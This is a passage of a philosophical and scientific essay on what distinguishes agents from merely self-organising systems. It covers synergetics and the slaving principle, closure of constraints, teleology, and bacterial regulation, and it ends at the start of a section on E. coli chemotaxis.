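# Teleological and Structural Self-Organisation as Criteria for Agency, and the Role of Downward Causation

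## Agents, levels of description and self-organising patterns

An agent is a system that regulates its own states and its interactions with its surroundings in pursuit of goals. Humans and other animals are familiar examples, and many biologists also include single cells. Self-organisation is the appearance of large-scale order from the interactions of many small parts, without anything outside arranging each part. Living things self-organise, but so do whirlpools, lasers and thunderstorms, which few people would call agents. Philosophers, biologists and physicists have tried for decades to explain the difference, which would help distinguish systems that have goals of their own from those that only appear to.

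A heated liquid and a swimming bacterium can both show order sustained by a flow of energy, but only the bacterium is commonly considered an agent. When a shallow layer of liquid is heated from below, it stays at rest and conducts heat as long as the temperature difference between bottom and top is small. Above a definite difference, the liquid starts to move and settles into a regular pattern of convection cells, or Bénard cells, with warm liquid rising in some places and cooler liquid sinking in others. These cells vanish when the heating stops. A bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating its flagella, the long filaments on its surface. By changing how often the rotation switches direction, it ends up, on average, where there is more sugar, a behaviour called chemotaxis. The bacterium also depends on a supply of energy, and it dies when it runs out of food.

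*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) reviews existing theories and finds no consensus about the threshold at which a merely self-organising system becomes an agent.

In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) propose the account of agency examined here. They argue that an agent compresses the detailed state of its parts into a few large-scale variables, without a scientist doing this for it (internal coarse-graining). Those variables then restrict what the parts can do next (downward causation). The system also generates these constraints itself, for its own maintenance. Horibe and Suzuki call self-organisation structural when the constraints or objectives come from outside and teleological when the system generates them, and they count only the teleological kind as agency. They classify bacteria as minimal agents and current language models as structurally self-organising.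 Their argument is conceptual, with examples from existing experiments and models, so its strength depends on whether each of these concepts can support the distinction they draw between agents and other systems.

### Microscopic states and macroscopic variables

The proposal presupposes a distinction between microscopic and macroscopic levels. Suppose a box contains four molecules, and we record only which half of the box each molecule is in. The microscopic state, X, lists the half for each molecule in order, such as left, left, right, left. There are sixteen possible lists. A macroscopic variable, V, summarises them. If V is the number of molecules in the left half, it has five possible values, and the value 3 covers four different lists. The mapping from lists to counts is a coarse-graining because it keeps how many molecules are on the left and discards which ones.

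The count supervenes on the list, which means that the count cannot change unless something in the list changes. For the number on the left to fall from 3 to 2, some molecule has to cross. But the list can change without changing the count, as when two molecules on opposite sides trade places. Philosophers use supervenience to say that a macroscopic level depends on its parts in this way. Someone can accept this and still hold any view about which level gives the better explanation, or about whether the higher level causes anything.

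Some coarse-grainings are more useful than others because they have dynamics of their own, meaning that the current coarse-grained state is enough to determine the probabilities of the next one. Suppose a box holds four molecules, and at every tick of a clock a random molecule crosses to the other half. If three molecules are on the left, the next count there is 2 with probability 3/4 and 4 with probability 1/4, whichever three they are. The count therefore has its own dynamics, because its next value depends only on its current value and chance. A coarser summary records only whether the left half holds a majority. If all four molecules are there, the majority is certain to survive the next tick, but if only three are, it disappears with probability 3/4. Someone who knows only that there is a majority can't tell which of these probabilities applies, so this summary, though legitimate, doesn't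 have dynamics of its own.

"Microscopic" refers to the finest level of description, which is whichever level the discussion starts from and need not be small. A cell, for example, is a whole relative to its molecules and a part relative to a tissue.

In the box, the physicist chooses to track the number of molecules on the left, and nothing about the four molecules depends on that choice. Horibe and Suzuki distinguish this ordinary coarse-graining from internal coarse-graining, which they take to be a feature of a system's own dynamics that would exist even if nobody were looking. They need the distinction because without it any heap of molecules would have as many macroscopic variables as there are ways of summarising it, and having such variables could not distinguish a bacterium from anything else.

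### Three conditions for agency

A proposal about what makes something an agent should also be checked against an account of which systems ought to count as agents and why. The most useful account here is *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), published sixteen years before Horibe and Suzuki's work. It argues that the definitions then current in robotics and cognitive science relied on terms that needed defining just as much as "agent" did. For example, a standard artificial intelligence textbook defined an agent as anything that perceives through sensors and acts through effectors, which leaves "perceives" and "acts" unexplained. *Defining Agency* starts instead from a deliberately minimal description, a system that does something by itself according to some goal or norm, and derives three conditions from it.

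The first condition is individuality, which means that a system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, lamp, pen and computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. A clock holds together physically, but what belongs to it as a clock still depends on people who want to tell the time. If an agent's identity also depended on an observer, that observer, being an agent too, would need another observer, and so on without end. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, organisms avoid this regress because a living cell continually rebuilds its own parts and boundary.

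They call the second condition interactional asymmetry: an agent is a source of what passes between it and its environment, and does not merely undergo it. This turns out to be surprisingly hard to pin down. One might say that the agent supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and spends almost nothing, and gliding is surely something the bird does. One might look instead for statistical signs that changes in the system precede changes in the environment. Yet a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it have nearly identical trajectories, apart from a split second at the start. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settled for a weaker notion, modulation, which they wrote down as follows. Let S be the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. Then

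dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

The first two equations are symmetrical in that each side affects the other, under a set of conditions Q that includes, for example, the presence of solid ground. The third is asymmetrical because the agent's state changes p, a subset of those conditions, over a limited period. The diver's muscles cause the change from standing on rock to falling through air, and gravity then causes nearly all of the motion. On this view, an agent can change the conditions of its interaction with the world and does so systematically, though not at every moment.

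The remaining condition is normativity, which requires that a system's behaviour can meet or fail to meet a standard belonging to the system. Barandiaran and colleagues insist that an observer's opinion of how well the system is doing cannot replace this standard. Planets cannot fail to follow the laws of motion, but a bacterium that swims the wrong way does fail, because its continued existence depends on finding food. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body and alter her dealings with her surroundings, but nobody regards them as her actions, since she has no standard that they could meet or fail to meet.

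They tried the conditions out on five cases:

| Case | An individual? | Source of the interaction? | Interaction answers to its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
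| Bacterium whose metabolism guides its chemotaxis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The kitten example shows that a system can have needs, and have them met, without being the agent in the interaction. The kitten's temperature stays within the range it needs, so the interaction satisfies a norm that comes from the kitten's own body, but the mother performs the action.

Barandiaran and colleagues built a fuller definition from these conditions. An agent is a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down in isolation, and this network modulates its coupling with the environment in ways that help to keep some of its own processes going. They think a living cell meets the definition, but they do not require life, so networks of neural activity or of social habits might qualify too. Their evidence that the three conditions suffice is that they find it very difficult to imagine a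 system that meets all of them and is not an agent. This is an appeal to intuition, and they acknowledge that they may have to revise the definition after later results. They also concede that the account of asymmetry as modulation is incomplete, partly because it is difficult to say what counts as modulating a parameter. The conditions still distinguish the bacterium from the liquid much more precisely than the word "goal-directed" does.

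### How patterns form without a goal

The physics of convection cells in a liquid also has its own vocabulary for wholes that govern their parts. Much of it comes from Hermann Haken, a physicist at Stuttgart who in 1970 coined the name "synergetics" for the study of how the parts of a system cooperate to produce large-scale structure. In *Synergetics* (1980), he described a mechanism that he took to be the same in fluids, lasers and chemical reactions, whatever their parts consist of.

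A control parameter is a quantity usually set from outside the system. For a liquid heated from below, it is the temperature difference between bottom and top. Small disturbances occur in the liquid all the time, and each can be broken down into modes, which are simple patterns of motion with their own amplitudes. As long as the temperature difference is small, every mode dies away and the liquid returns to rest. At the critical point, one or a few modes stop dying away. Beyond it, they grow and compete with one another, and the modes that prevail determine the visible pattern. Haken called the amplitudes of these prevailing modes order parameters. The honeycomb pattern that convection often produces has three, each belonging to a plane wave. In a laser, the control parameter is the power fed in, and the order parameter is the strength of the light field. Below the critical power the atoms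 emit a jumble of short wave tracks, as in an ordinary lamp, and above it they emit a single regular wave.

So few quantities suffice because the modes change at different speeds. The growth rate of the winning mode passes through zero at the critical point, so its amplitude changes very slowly nearby, while all the other modes still decay at their usual fast rates. *How causal is "circular causality"?* (Schmietendorf, 2026), a philosophical review of synergetics, explains that the fast modes therefore adjust almost instantly to values determined by the slow ones and can be dropped from the description. Haken called this the slaving principle and noted that the term carries no ethical meaning.

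A case with only two modes shows the whole mechanism. Let q₁ be the amplitude of the slow mode and q₂ that of a fast one, and let a prime stand for the rate of change over time:

q₁′ = a q₁ − q₁ q₂

q₂′ = −g q₂ + q₁²

One can picture q₁ as the strength of the rolling motion, with its sign giving the direction of the rolls, and q₂ as the resulting distortion of the liquid's temperature profile. Without rolling motion, q₂ decays at the rate g. The rolling motion increases q₂ through the term q₁², and q₂ damps the rolling motion through the term −q₁q₂. The control parameter a has its critical point at a = 0. When a is negative, both amplitudes shrink to zero and the liquid is at rest. When a is positive, the state of rest is unstable and even the slightest disturbance of q₁ grows.

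Now let g be much larger than a. Then q₂ reaches the value at which its own gain and loss balance long before q₁ has changed appreciably. Setting q₂′ to zero gives that value, q₂ ≈ q₁²/g. With this in the first equation, the fast mode drops out altogether:

q₁′ = a q₁ − q₁³/g

One equation now replaces the two. Its right-hand side is zero at q₁ = 0, the unstable state of rest, and at q₁ = ±√(ag). For a = 0.1 and g = 10, this gives q₁ = ±1, with q₂ = 0.1 in either case.

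With the same numbers, the fast mode follows the slow one, but a brief disturbance of the fast mode barely affects the slow one. Suppose the system has settled with the slow mode at q₁ = 1, and something pushes the fast mode up from 0.1 to 0.5. Within half a unit of time the excess is almost gone, and q₁ has fallen by only about four per cent. If something instead pushes the slow mode down from 1 to 0.5, the fast mode drops to about 0.025 within the same half unit. The two then rise together, and q₁ takes about 25 units of time to come within one per cent of its old value.

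A chance initial disturbance determines which of the two states the system ends up in. A convection roll that turns clockwise, for example, could just as well have turned the other way. Haken compared this to a ball on the ridge between two equally deep valleys. The landscape is symmetrical, but the ball ends up on one side of it, which physicists call symmetry breaking.

The two-mode system is also a standard test for methods that look for order parameters in data. In *Identification of Order Parameters and Invariant Manifolds for Stochastic Systems from Data*, Honisch and Friedrich added random noise to both equations and asked whether an analyst could identify the slow variable from the resulting time series alone. They tried two criteria: the order parameter should be the combination of variables that drifts most slowly on average, and it should have the highest information entropy, meaning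 that its values are the most spread out and hardest to guess. Both looked promising, and they concluded that a single noisy equation can describe the order parameter. They had tested the methods on only two variables, and said that systems with many more were still to be tried. The choice of q₁ as the macroscopic variable has a basis in the dynamics, because the two variables change at different speeds. But the analyst still had to find that difference, and Haken warned that the choice of relevant features in a complex system need not be unique and may depend on the purpose of the research.

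### The loop between whole and parts

In the two equations, the slow amplitude, which describes the pattern as a whole, determines what the fast mode does, and the fast mode limits the slow amplitude, which would otherwise grow for ever. Haken illustrated this with language. A newborn child has to take on the language that surrounds it, and in that sense the language "slaves" the child, yet there would be no language without speakers. He concluded that order parameters and parts condition each other, and that the usual idea of one thing causing the next does not seem to apply. Whether an order parameter causes anything, or is only a convenient description of what the parts do, is a separate dispute. On either reading, a pan of hot liquid contains a loop that runs from the parts to the whole and back.

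The two-mode system has both a loop of this kind and a tendency to return to a preferred state after a disturbance, so neither can be what marks an agent. If a push carries q₁ from 1 to −0.5, the system moves on to −1 and stays there, and nothing in the equations makes this a failure. López-Díaz and Gershenson make a more general objection. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all show stable or recurrent behaviour, so granting agency wherever an observer can pick out a preferred state does not distinguish between them. They count Barandiaran and colleagues among those who rely on adaptive self-stabilisation. That seems a little harsh, because the 2009 definition requires the norm to come from the system's own organisation, but the objection is sound against looser accounts.

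The liquid also nearly meets the rest of Horibe and Suzuki's description. They cite the slaving principle as a phenomenon related to internal coarse-graining, because the separation of time scales itself compresses microscopic information. The liquid's convection cells also generate constraints. They are the paradigm of self-organisation in Barandiaran's (2025) *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, which adopts a definition on which a pattern must produce at least one of the constraints that maintain it. Once the cells exist, they restrict how each bit of liquid can move, and that motion keeps the cells in existence. Self-generated constraints can therefore distinguish the bacterium from the liquid only if it matters which constraints a system generates.

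Barandiaran's reasons for not counting convection cells as agents support the same conclusion. He grants them a rudimentary identity, since they form without outside instruction and the pattern helps to sustain itself. But the cells depend on a temperature difference that they do nothing to secure. They disappear when it does, just as a tornado dies when the weather changes, and neither can do anything to prevent this. He adds that the molecules all contribute to the pattern in the same way, so a convection cell lacks the distinct parts with distinct functions found in even a very simple living cell.

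In the two-mode equations, the control parameter a is a fixed number. The person at the stove sets it, and no value of q₁ or q₂ changes it. The model therefore lacks the third equation in the 2009 definition, by which the state of the system alters the conditions of its own interaction. Real convection does affect its conditions, since convection cells carry heat upward faster than conduction would. But if nobody kept the bottom of the pan hot, this would hasten the loss of the temperature difference on which the cells depend. A bacterium's swimming, by contrast, helps maintain the conditions it depends on, because it brings the bacterium to the sugar its metabolism needs, and that metabolism supplies the energy for swimming.

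## How an organisation can have ends of its own

When we say that food is the goal of a bacterium's swimming, we claim more than that the swimming happens to keep the bacterium alive. Immanuel Kant addressed this problem in sections 64 to 66 of the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), where he asked what would make something a "natural purpose", a thing that has an end even though nobody designed it to have one.

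Kant first described a natural purpose as a thing that is both cause and effect of itself. A tree produces other trees of its kind. It also produces itself, because it grows by turning what it absorbs into its own substance. Its parts also sustain one another, since the tree grows the leaves but will die if it repeatedly loses them. The parts of a watch also exist for the sake of one another, since each wheel is there to move the next. But no wheel makes another wheel, and a watch that loses a part doesn't grow a new one. Kant concluded that the parts of a natural purpose must produce as well as serve one another, so that each is both an end and a means.

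Kant treated purpose as a principle that guides the study of organisms, not as knowledge of what causes them. He took scientific explanation to be mechanical, on Newton's model, and could not see how mechanical causes would make an organism's parts depend on one another. Later theorists have tried to replace his guiding principle with a physical description of how the parts produce one another.

One early attempt was autopoiesis, or self-production, a theory that the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that continually produces its own components and sets itself apart from its surroundings as a unit. Their model case was the cell, whose reactions make the membrane that holds the reacting molecules together. Maturana and Varela nonetheless called living systems purposeless, because they thought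 purposes belonged only to an observer's description. Varela later changed his mind and argued, in an article with Andreas Weber published in 2002 after his death, that life has intrinsic teleology, an orientation towards ends that comes from the organism itself.

### Constraints and how long they last

The theory of autopoiesis left it unclear what has to depend on what. In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) answered that constraints have to depend on constraints, and they defined each term.

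Take a process in which A becomes B. A structure C is a constraint on that process, over a timescale τ, if it meets two conditions:

1. Over τ, the process turns out differently under the influence of C than it would without it.
2. Over τ, the process leaves unchanged the features of C that make this difference.

An enzyme meets both conditions. It speeds up a reaction that might otherwise take centuries, and it comes out of the reaction unchanged. It meets them only over the time the reaction takes, because over shorter times it changes as it binds to the molecule it acts on, and over longer times it breaks down. The same object can therefore be a constraint on one timescale and not on another. The reacting molecules are not constraints on the reaction, because the reaction uses them up.

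Under this definition, a constraint channels matter and energy without supplying any. The heart looks like a counterexample because it gives the blood kinetic energy. Montévil and Mossio reply that this energy comes from chemical stores in the muscle cells, which each beat depletes. The constraint is the heart's architecture, which stays the same through a beat.

Since constraints wear out, something has to renew them. Constraint A depends on constraint B when B channels a process that produces or repairs the features A needs to work. For example, a cell's ribosomes, which make proteins, build an enzyme by following messenger RNA, a copy of a gene. Both the ribosomes and the messenger RNA survive the process, so both are constraints on it, and the enzyme depends on them. The dependence is direct if no later process contributes to the feature. Messenger RNA directly influences how many copies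 of the enzyme a cell makes, but it influences the enzyme's final shape only indirectly, because other proteins help to fold it afterwards.

A set of constraints is closed if each member depends directly on at least one other member and helps to renew at least one other member, directly or indirectly. The set must also not be divisible into two sets that are each closed. Suppose constraints C2 and C5 help to renew C4, C4 renews C3, C3 renews C2, and C2 also renews C1. Only C2, C3 and C4 form a closed set. C5 is excluded because no member renews it, and C1 because it doesn't help to renew any member.

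Closure also requires constraints that work at different speeds to support one another in both directions. Let t₂, t₃ and t₄ be the timescales on which C2, C3 and C4 act. C4 renews C3 on timescale t₄, C3 renews C2 on t₃, and C2 renews C4 on t₂. If we subtract, for each constraint, the timescale on which it acts from the timescale on which its partner renews it, the differences cancel out around the loop:

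(t₄ − t₃) + (t₃ − t₂) + (t₂ − t₄) = 0

Unless all three timescales are equal, at least one constraint acts faster than its partner renews it, and at least one acts more slowly. Alkaline phosphatase is an example of the slower kind. The body makes this enzyme quickly, but it constrains the slow hardening of bone, which needs a steady supply of it. A snapshot of an organism therefore can't establish that the organism is closed. In an adult mammal, the relevant processes last from a fraction of a second to a substantial part of its life.

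Montévil and Mossio require direct dependence to exclude looser forms of cooperation. If some members of a group hunt and others cook, each side benefits from the other, but the hunt maintains the cooks' bodies only through further processes. They admit they give no theoretical justification for this requirement beyond the thought that, because organisms are complex, each part needs close control.

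### A cell with three constraints

A much simplified cell shows how closure works and how it can fail. It has a membrane, an enzyme and a transporter. The enzyme joins fatty molecules into the lipids that make up the membrane, and it works only with a zinc ion attached. The transporter is a protein that spans the membrane and lets zinc in, and it takes on its working shape only inside a membrane. The example assumes a supply of fatty molecules and the ribosomes that make the protein chains, although in a real cell the ribosomes would belong to the closed set too. It also counts the entry of zinc and its attachment to the enzyme as a single process.

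| Constraint | Process it channels | What it renews | First link to fail without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Folding of transporter chains into their working shape | Transporter | New transporter chains stay unfolded |
| Enzyme | Joining of fatty molecules into lipids | Membrane | The membrane loses lipids that nothing replaces |
| Transporter | Passage of zinc into the cell | Enzyme | New enzyme chains lack zinc and do not work |

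Losing one constraint eventually leads to the loss of the other two. If we remove the transporters, the existing enzymes keep working for a while. As they break down, their replacements have no zinc, so lipid production stops and the membrane begins to leak and fall apart. By then new transporters have nowhere to fold, even though the ribosomes are still making their protein chains.

Closure can also fail when every part is present and working. Suppose zinc could pass through the membrane unaided. The transporter would still let zinc in, but the enzyme would no longer depend on the transporter. The enzyme would renew the membrane and the membrane would renew the transporter, but nothing in the set would renew the enzyme. This cell might well outlast the original, because it has one fewer way to break down. Closure therefore concerns how a system's parts come to exist, not how robust the system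 is. Real cells are less fragile than either version because their constraints usually belong to several overlapping loops.

### From closure to a goal

Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, argue that closure gives a system a goal of its own. A heart's contractions, for example, circulate blood, which keeps the body alive, including the heart. The contractions therefore help to maintain the conditions that produce them. A system whose activity contributes to its own conditions of existence in this way partly determines itself. Mossio and Bich identify the system's goal with those conditions, since the system continues to exist partly because its activity maintains them. A knife's cutting does not help to keep the knife in existence, so its goal has to come from a maker or a user.

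Today's heartbeats help preserve the heart that will beat tomorrow. Every cause comes before its effect, so the future does not have to act on the past. The circle appears only when we describe what depends on what without including the times.

Many loops of cause and effect have nothing to do with goals, so the argument needs a further step. Mossio and Bich hold that a system determines itself only if it constrains itself, meaning that it produces some of the constraints that make the loop possible. They draw on the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who compared organisms with heat engines. An engine turns heat into work because its cylinder and piston restrict how the hot gas can expand, but the engine's work does not build the cylinder. A cell uses part of its work to build and repair the structures that channel its energy. In organisms, these structures also depend on one another, so self-constraint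 takes the form of closure.

Closure provides a standard as well as a goal. The system must behave in certain ways to continue existing, and Mossio and Bich treat its conditions of existence as the norms of its activity. They define a biological function as what a constraint does within a closed set of constraints. For example, the transporter's function in the three-part cell is to let in zinc.

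Biologists can investigate whether a system's effects help to maintain it and whether it makes its own constraints, because these are questions about causes. But no experiment could show whether the system's continued existence counts as its goal. That depends on whether this use of "goal" captures what people wanted from the word, and most of the objections concern this point.

### Water, whirlpools, flames and chemical loops

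The water cycle is the easiest case to exclude, although its parts seem to maintain one another. Clouds produce rain, rain feeds rivers, rivers fill lakes, and lakes evaporate into clouds. Each part turns into the next, rather than staying the same while channelling a process. The water is channelled mainly by the shape of the ground, which the cycle does not produce. Rivers do carve their beds, but Mossio and Bich point out that water would still circulate if they did not. The philosopher Georg Toepfer had counted such cycles as teleological, and this test gives a principled reason to disagree.

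A whirlpool over a drain is a harder case, like a convection cell, because its pattern restricts the motion that sustains it. But the basin, the drain and the supply of water all come from outside, and the whirlpool has no distinct parts. At most it is a single constraint that helps to sustain itself. That isn't enough for closure, because each constraint in a closed set must depend on another in the set.

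A candle flame does more to maintain itself. The philosopher Mark Bickhard noted that it keeps its temperature high enough for combustion, vaporises fresh wax, and sets up an air current that brings in oxygen and carries away waste. The hot zone and the air current renew each other, since the hot zone drives the current and the current supplies it with oxygen. On a strict reading of Montévil and Mossio's definition, however, the flame does not realise closure, because the hot zone does not qualify as a constraint. It loses heat to the wax and the air, and they state that a structure does not count as a constraint merely because another process makes up for what it loses.

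Theorists disagree about whether flames and other patterns that need a flow of energy constrain themselves, or whether external conditions are enough to determine their behaviour. Mossio and Bich leave the question open, but accept that if these patterns do constrain themselves, they have a minimal form of intrinsic teleology, even though they lack closure and their parts have no functions. This concession is awkward because it means that having a goal of one's own requires only self-constraint. Closure would then distinguish organisms from flames, but it would not be what gives organisms their goals.

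The last case is an autocatalytic set, a group of molecules that speed up one another's production. Suppose molecule A catalyses the production of B, B that of C, and C that of A. Each catalyst survives the reaction it speeds up, each depends directly on another, and the loop doesn't split into smaller ones, so the set seems to meet every condition for closure. Mossio and Bich cite such sets as theoretical models of closure but know of no clear non-living example in nature. They add that any real chemical system with closure would be complex enough to be borderline biological, and that they would accept it as teleological. Their answer is consistent, but a loop of three catalysts is not very complex, and few people would say it has a goal.

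### Who benefits

García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, uses the autocatalytic set as his main counterexample to theories of this family. He argues that it fits the definition of autopoiesis except that it has no boundary of its own. Maturana and Varela excluded such sets for that reason, since an external container determines where the reactions take place. García-Valdecasas thinks the exclusion is arbitrary because Varela also said that the definition concerned a living thing's organisation and not its materials. But a membrane that a cell makes for itself is part of its organisation, as the three-part cell illustrates, so Maturana and Varela have a fair reply. His objection is stronger against closure of constraints, which does not require the system to produce a physical boundary.

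His deeper complaint is that nothing in the set benefits from the reactions. The new molecules of A, B and C are different from those that produced them, and the "set" is only an abstraction. He thinks the organisational account has the same gap. It shows that each constraint is necessary for the others, but not that supporting the others is its purpose. Hearts are necessary for heart attacks, for example, but causing heart attacks is not their purpose.

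The heart attack example does not count against Mossio and Bich's account, because heart attacks do not help maintain the organism and so are not functions by their definition. The point about molecules applies equally to cells, which also replace their molecules. García-Valdecasas therefore needs to show that a cell is an individual in a way that the autocatalytic set is not. To show this, he uses the autogen, a hypothetical chemical system that the anthropologist Terrence Deacon proposed as a model of how the first ends arose.

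An autogen combines two processes. In one, a set of molecules catalyse one another's production, as in the loop of A, B and C. In the other, molecules assemble themselves into a closed shell, as the outer shells of viruses do. The two processes become linked if the reactions release shell-forming molecules as a by-product:

1. The reactions run, and shell molecules build up where the reactions are fastest.
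2. A shell forms there and tends to enclose some of the catalysts.
3. The shell cuts the catalysts off from fresh material, so the reactions stop before the catalysts drift apart.
4. If something breaks the shell where raw material is available, the reactions start again and produce new shell molecules.
5. The system closes up again, or forms more than one copy of itself.

The shell keeps the catalysts from using up their raw material and dispersing, while the catalysts produce the molecules that make up the shell. Each process supports the other and stops it from running to exhaustion. According to García-Valdecasas, this mutual restraint is a higher-order constraint that unifies the system and makes it an individual that can benefit from its own work. He denies that whirlpools, flames and simple autocatalytic sets have ends, because they only use up the conditions they depend on. He supports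 this with the principle that self-organising systems produce entropy as fast as they can. Physicists dispute how widely that principle holds, but his contrast requires only the weaker claim that a flame does not conserve its fuel.

The autogen improves on the bare autocatalytic set because it includes a way of surviving damage. However, one could also describe it as closure between two constraints, the catalysts and the shell, and it's hard to see what the higher-order constraint adds to their effects on each other. García-Valdecasas considers the objection that he assumes the notion of benefit he wants to explain, and answers that an account of ends has to include benefit from the start. That leaves him much closer to Mossio and Bich than he suggests, since both accounts treat the system's continued existence as what is good for it. An intact autogen also does nothing until something breaks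 it, so even if it has an end, it is a poor example of an agent.

### Goals from ancestry and from the surroundings

The most widely held naturalistic account of biological purpose is the selected-effect account, developed by philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander. On this account, a trait is for whatever its earlier instances did that led natural selection to preserve it. Hearts are for pumping blood because ancestral hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive and reproduce. Those hearts also made a thudding sound, but making it is not what hearts are for, because the sound did not help their owners survive or reproduce.

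These accounts are strongest in explaining malfunction. A weak heart is still supposed to pump well, whether or not its owner survives, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping well. Fulda argues in *Naturalizing Biological Agency* that the organisational account has more trouble here. If a system's norms are its conditions of existence, it seems that the system can violate them only by ceasing to exist. But an animal can fail to catch an insect, or to lower its temperature slightly, without dying. One could reply that each function can contribute more or less to survival. The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo made a related point when he objected that autopoiesis allowed only for survival or death. He added regulation to self-production by requiring a living system to respond to how close it is to the limits of its survival.

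Mossio and Bich object to selected-effect accounts because natural selection presupposes organisms that already keep themselves alive and reproduce. They also object that these accounts locate the goal in a lineage, which makes an individual organism's current activity irrelevant to whether it has goals. Suppose chemists assembled a bacterium from molecules, identical to a natural one. It would swim towards sugar and repair its membrane, but it would have no ancestors, so on a selected-effect account its parts would have no functions. The organisational account implies that they would have functions, which is more plausible. Evolutionary history explains how organisms came to have the parts they do, but it need not also determine whether they have ends.

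The biologist Daniel McShea argues that the source of an organism's direction lies outside it, in the present. On his view, a goal-directed thing moves within a larger field that guides it back when it strays. A bacterium swimming towards food is inside a chemical gradient much larger than itself, which can redirect it wherever it ends up. This explains how the bacterium can correct its course without a map of its surroundings. But a ball in a bowl is also inside a larger field that brings it back to the bottom, and being at the bottom is of no use to the ball. The field therefore helps to explain why behaviour is persistent, but not why the outcome matters to the system, which is what closure is meant to explain. The two accounts are compatible unless one takes the field to be the whole source of the goal.

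### What goals add to an explanation

Fulda also objects that the organisational account offers the wrong kind of explanation. Saying that a cheetah turned left in order to catch a gazelle implies that it would have turned right if the gazelle had gone right, because the explanation depends on what the goal would have required in other circumstances. The claim that turning left helped keep the cheetah alive identifies one causal contribution to its survival, but doesn't imply anything about what the cheetah would have done if the gazelle had gone right.

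Fulda contrasts this with an ecological account, which he associates with the philosopher Denis Walsh. It defines a goal as a state that a system tends to reach across many circumstances by varying its responses to suit its surroundings. This accounts for the cheetah's flexibility but gives no physical criterion for which systems are agents. Fulda proposes combining the two accounts, using the pattern of behaviour to identify agency and closure to explain what makes that behaviour physically possible. He compares agency with viscosity, which honey, water and milk all have although their molecules differ. A physicist can use a liquid's viscosity to explain how it flows without tracking its molecules, but the molecules still explain why it is viscous.

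The combination seems to give each account the right role. Guided missiles also vary their path to reach a target, so behaviour alone cannot establish that a goal belongs to the system. Closure could help establish this. Combining the accounts would also mean abandoning the organisational idea that self-maintenance by itself explains why an organism did one thing and not another.

DiFrisco and Gawne take a more sceptical view, arguing in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology* in 2025 that biology doesn't need the concept of agency. The criticism, as López-Díaz and Gershenson describe it, is that "agency" is often an intuitive label for behaviour that biologists don't yet understand, and that experiments can't refute claims about it. The term adds nothing if agency is no different from ordinary mechanisms, predictive regulation or self-stabilisation.

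López-Díaz and Gershenson accept the demand for tests and reply that, beyond these mechanisms, agency requires an organisation in which the system produces and maintains its own means of sensing and acting. To test a claim of closure, they propose that an investigator first specify the behaviour to be explained and the boundary of the system. The investigator then identifies structures that persist while faster processes run through them, and maps which structures produce or repair which others. The next step is to disable each structure, with controls for general damage, and check whether the behaviour fails as the map predicts. The investigator then tests whether the system can, without outside help, restore or replace what it lost. Finally, the analysis has to give similar results with other reasonable choices of boundary and timescale.

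For the three-part cell, this would mean blocking the transporters and checking that the enzymes lose their zinc before the membrane fails. If the enzymes kept working as before, the claim of closure would be false. This answers the objection that such claims cannot be refuted, at least for closure. But the experiments would all use the ordinary methods of molecular biology, so they do not yet answer the objection that agency is unnecessary. López-Díaz and Gershenson agree that mechanistic explanation is still indispensable, and they present their tests as a research programme that has no results so far.

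### Closure without agency

López-Díaz and Gershenson also deny that closure is sufficient for agency. They separate four conditions that other authors often run together:

| Condition | What the system does | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Regenerates the constraints it needs to continue, while exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings | Ordered flow that does not maintain its own constraints |
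| Goal-directedness | Favours changes that keep it viable and compensates for disturbances | A goal that someone else assigns, or a simple return to equilibrium |
| Agency | Adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in the light of possible futures, through an internal structure that it maintains | Feedback control over variables that someone else has fixed |
| Open-endedness | Changes the variables, responses and norms that define what matters to it | Adjustment within a fixed range of possibilities |

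They do not present these as stages that every system must pass through. A virus on its own does not regenerate its constraints, for instance, but inside a host cell it can take part in processes that resemble those of an agent. They classify an autogen as at most a precursor of agency, and as a candidate for minimal autonomy if someone can show that it regenerates its constraints.

The three-part cell has closure, but it takes in zinc at whatever rate its surroundings allow and does not compensate when zinc becomes scarce. A cell that made more transporters whenever its zinc ran low would compensate, and would be goal-directed in this sense. A cell that made more transporters in response to a signal that usually comes before a shortage would begin to meet the condition for agency, as long as it also produced and maintained the machinery that detects the signal.

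Anticipation is a demanding requirement. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde require only that a system modulate its interaction with its surroundings in a way that serves its own norms, as a cell does when it compensates for a shortage. But both accounts require closure together with some control over what passes between the system and its environment. Horibe and Suzuki define teleological self-organisation by constraints that a system generates for its own maintenance, and the three-part cell generates such constraints without this control.

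## Regulation and anticipation in bacteria

The three-part cell maintains itself but lacks what Di Paolo (2005) called adaptivity, the capacity to detect and correct a drift towards the limits of viability. A system's organisation breaks down beyond these limits, for example when it gets hot enough for its proteins to unfold. Before reaching a limit, an adaptive system responds differently depending on whether it is moving towards the limit or away from it.

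A bacterium regulates itself when it opens channels and releases salts in response to rising pressure. A thick wall may also stop it from bursting in fresh water, but this is only toughness, because the wall does the same thing whatever the pressure. The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* is a clear example of a bacterium that responds early. When food is short, its cells gather into fruiting bodies, where some turn into hardy spores. According to *The cognitive cell*, a review of bacterial behaviour, a drop in nutrients is enough to start this process, which biologists long assumed was triggered by starvation, and the process stops if nutrients increase again.

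### How *E. coli* climbs a gradient

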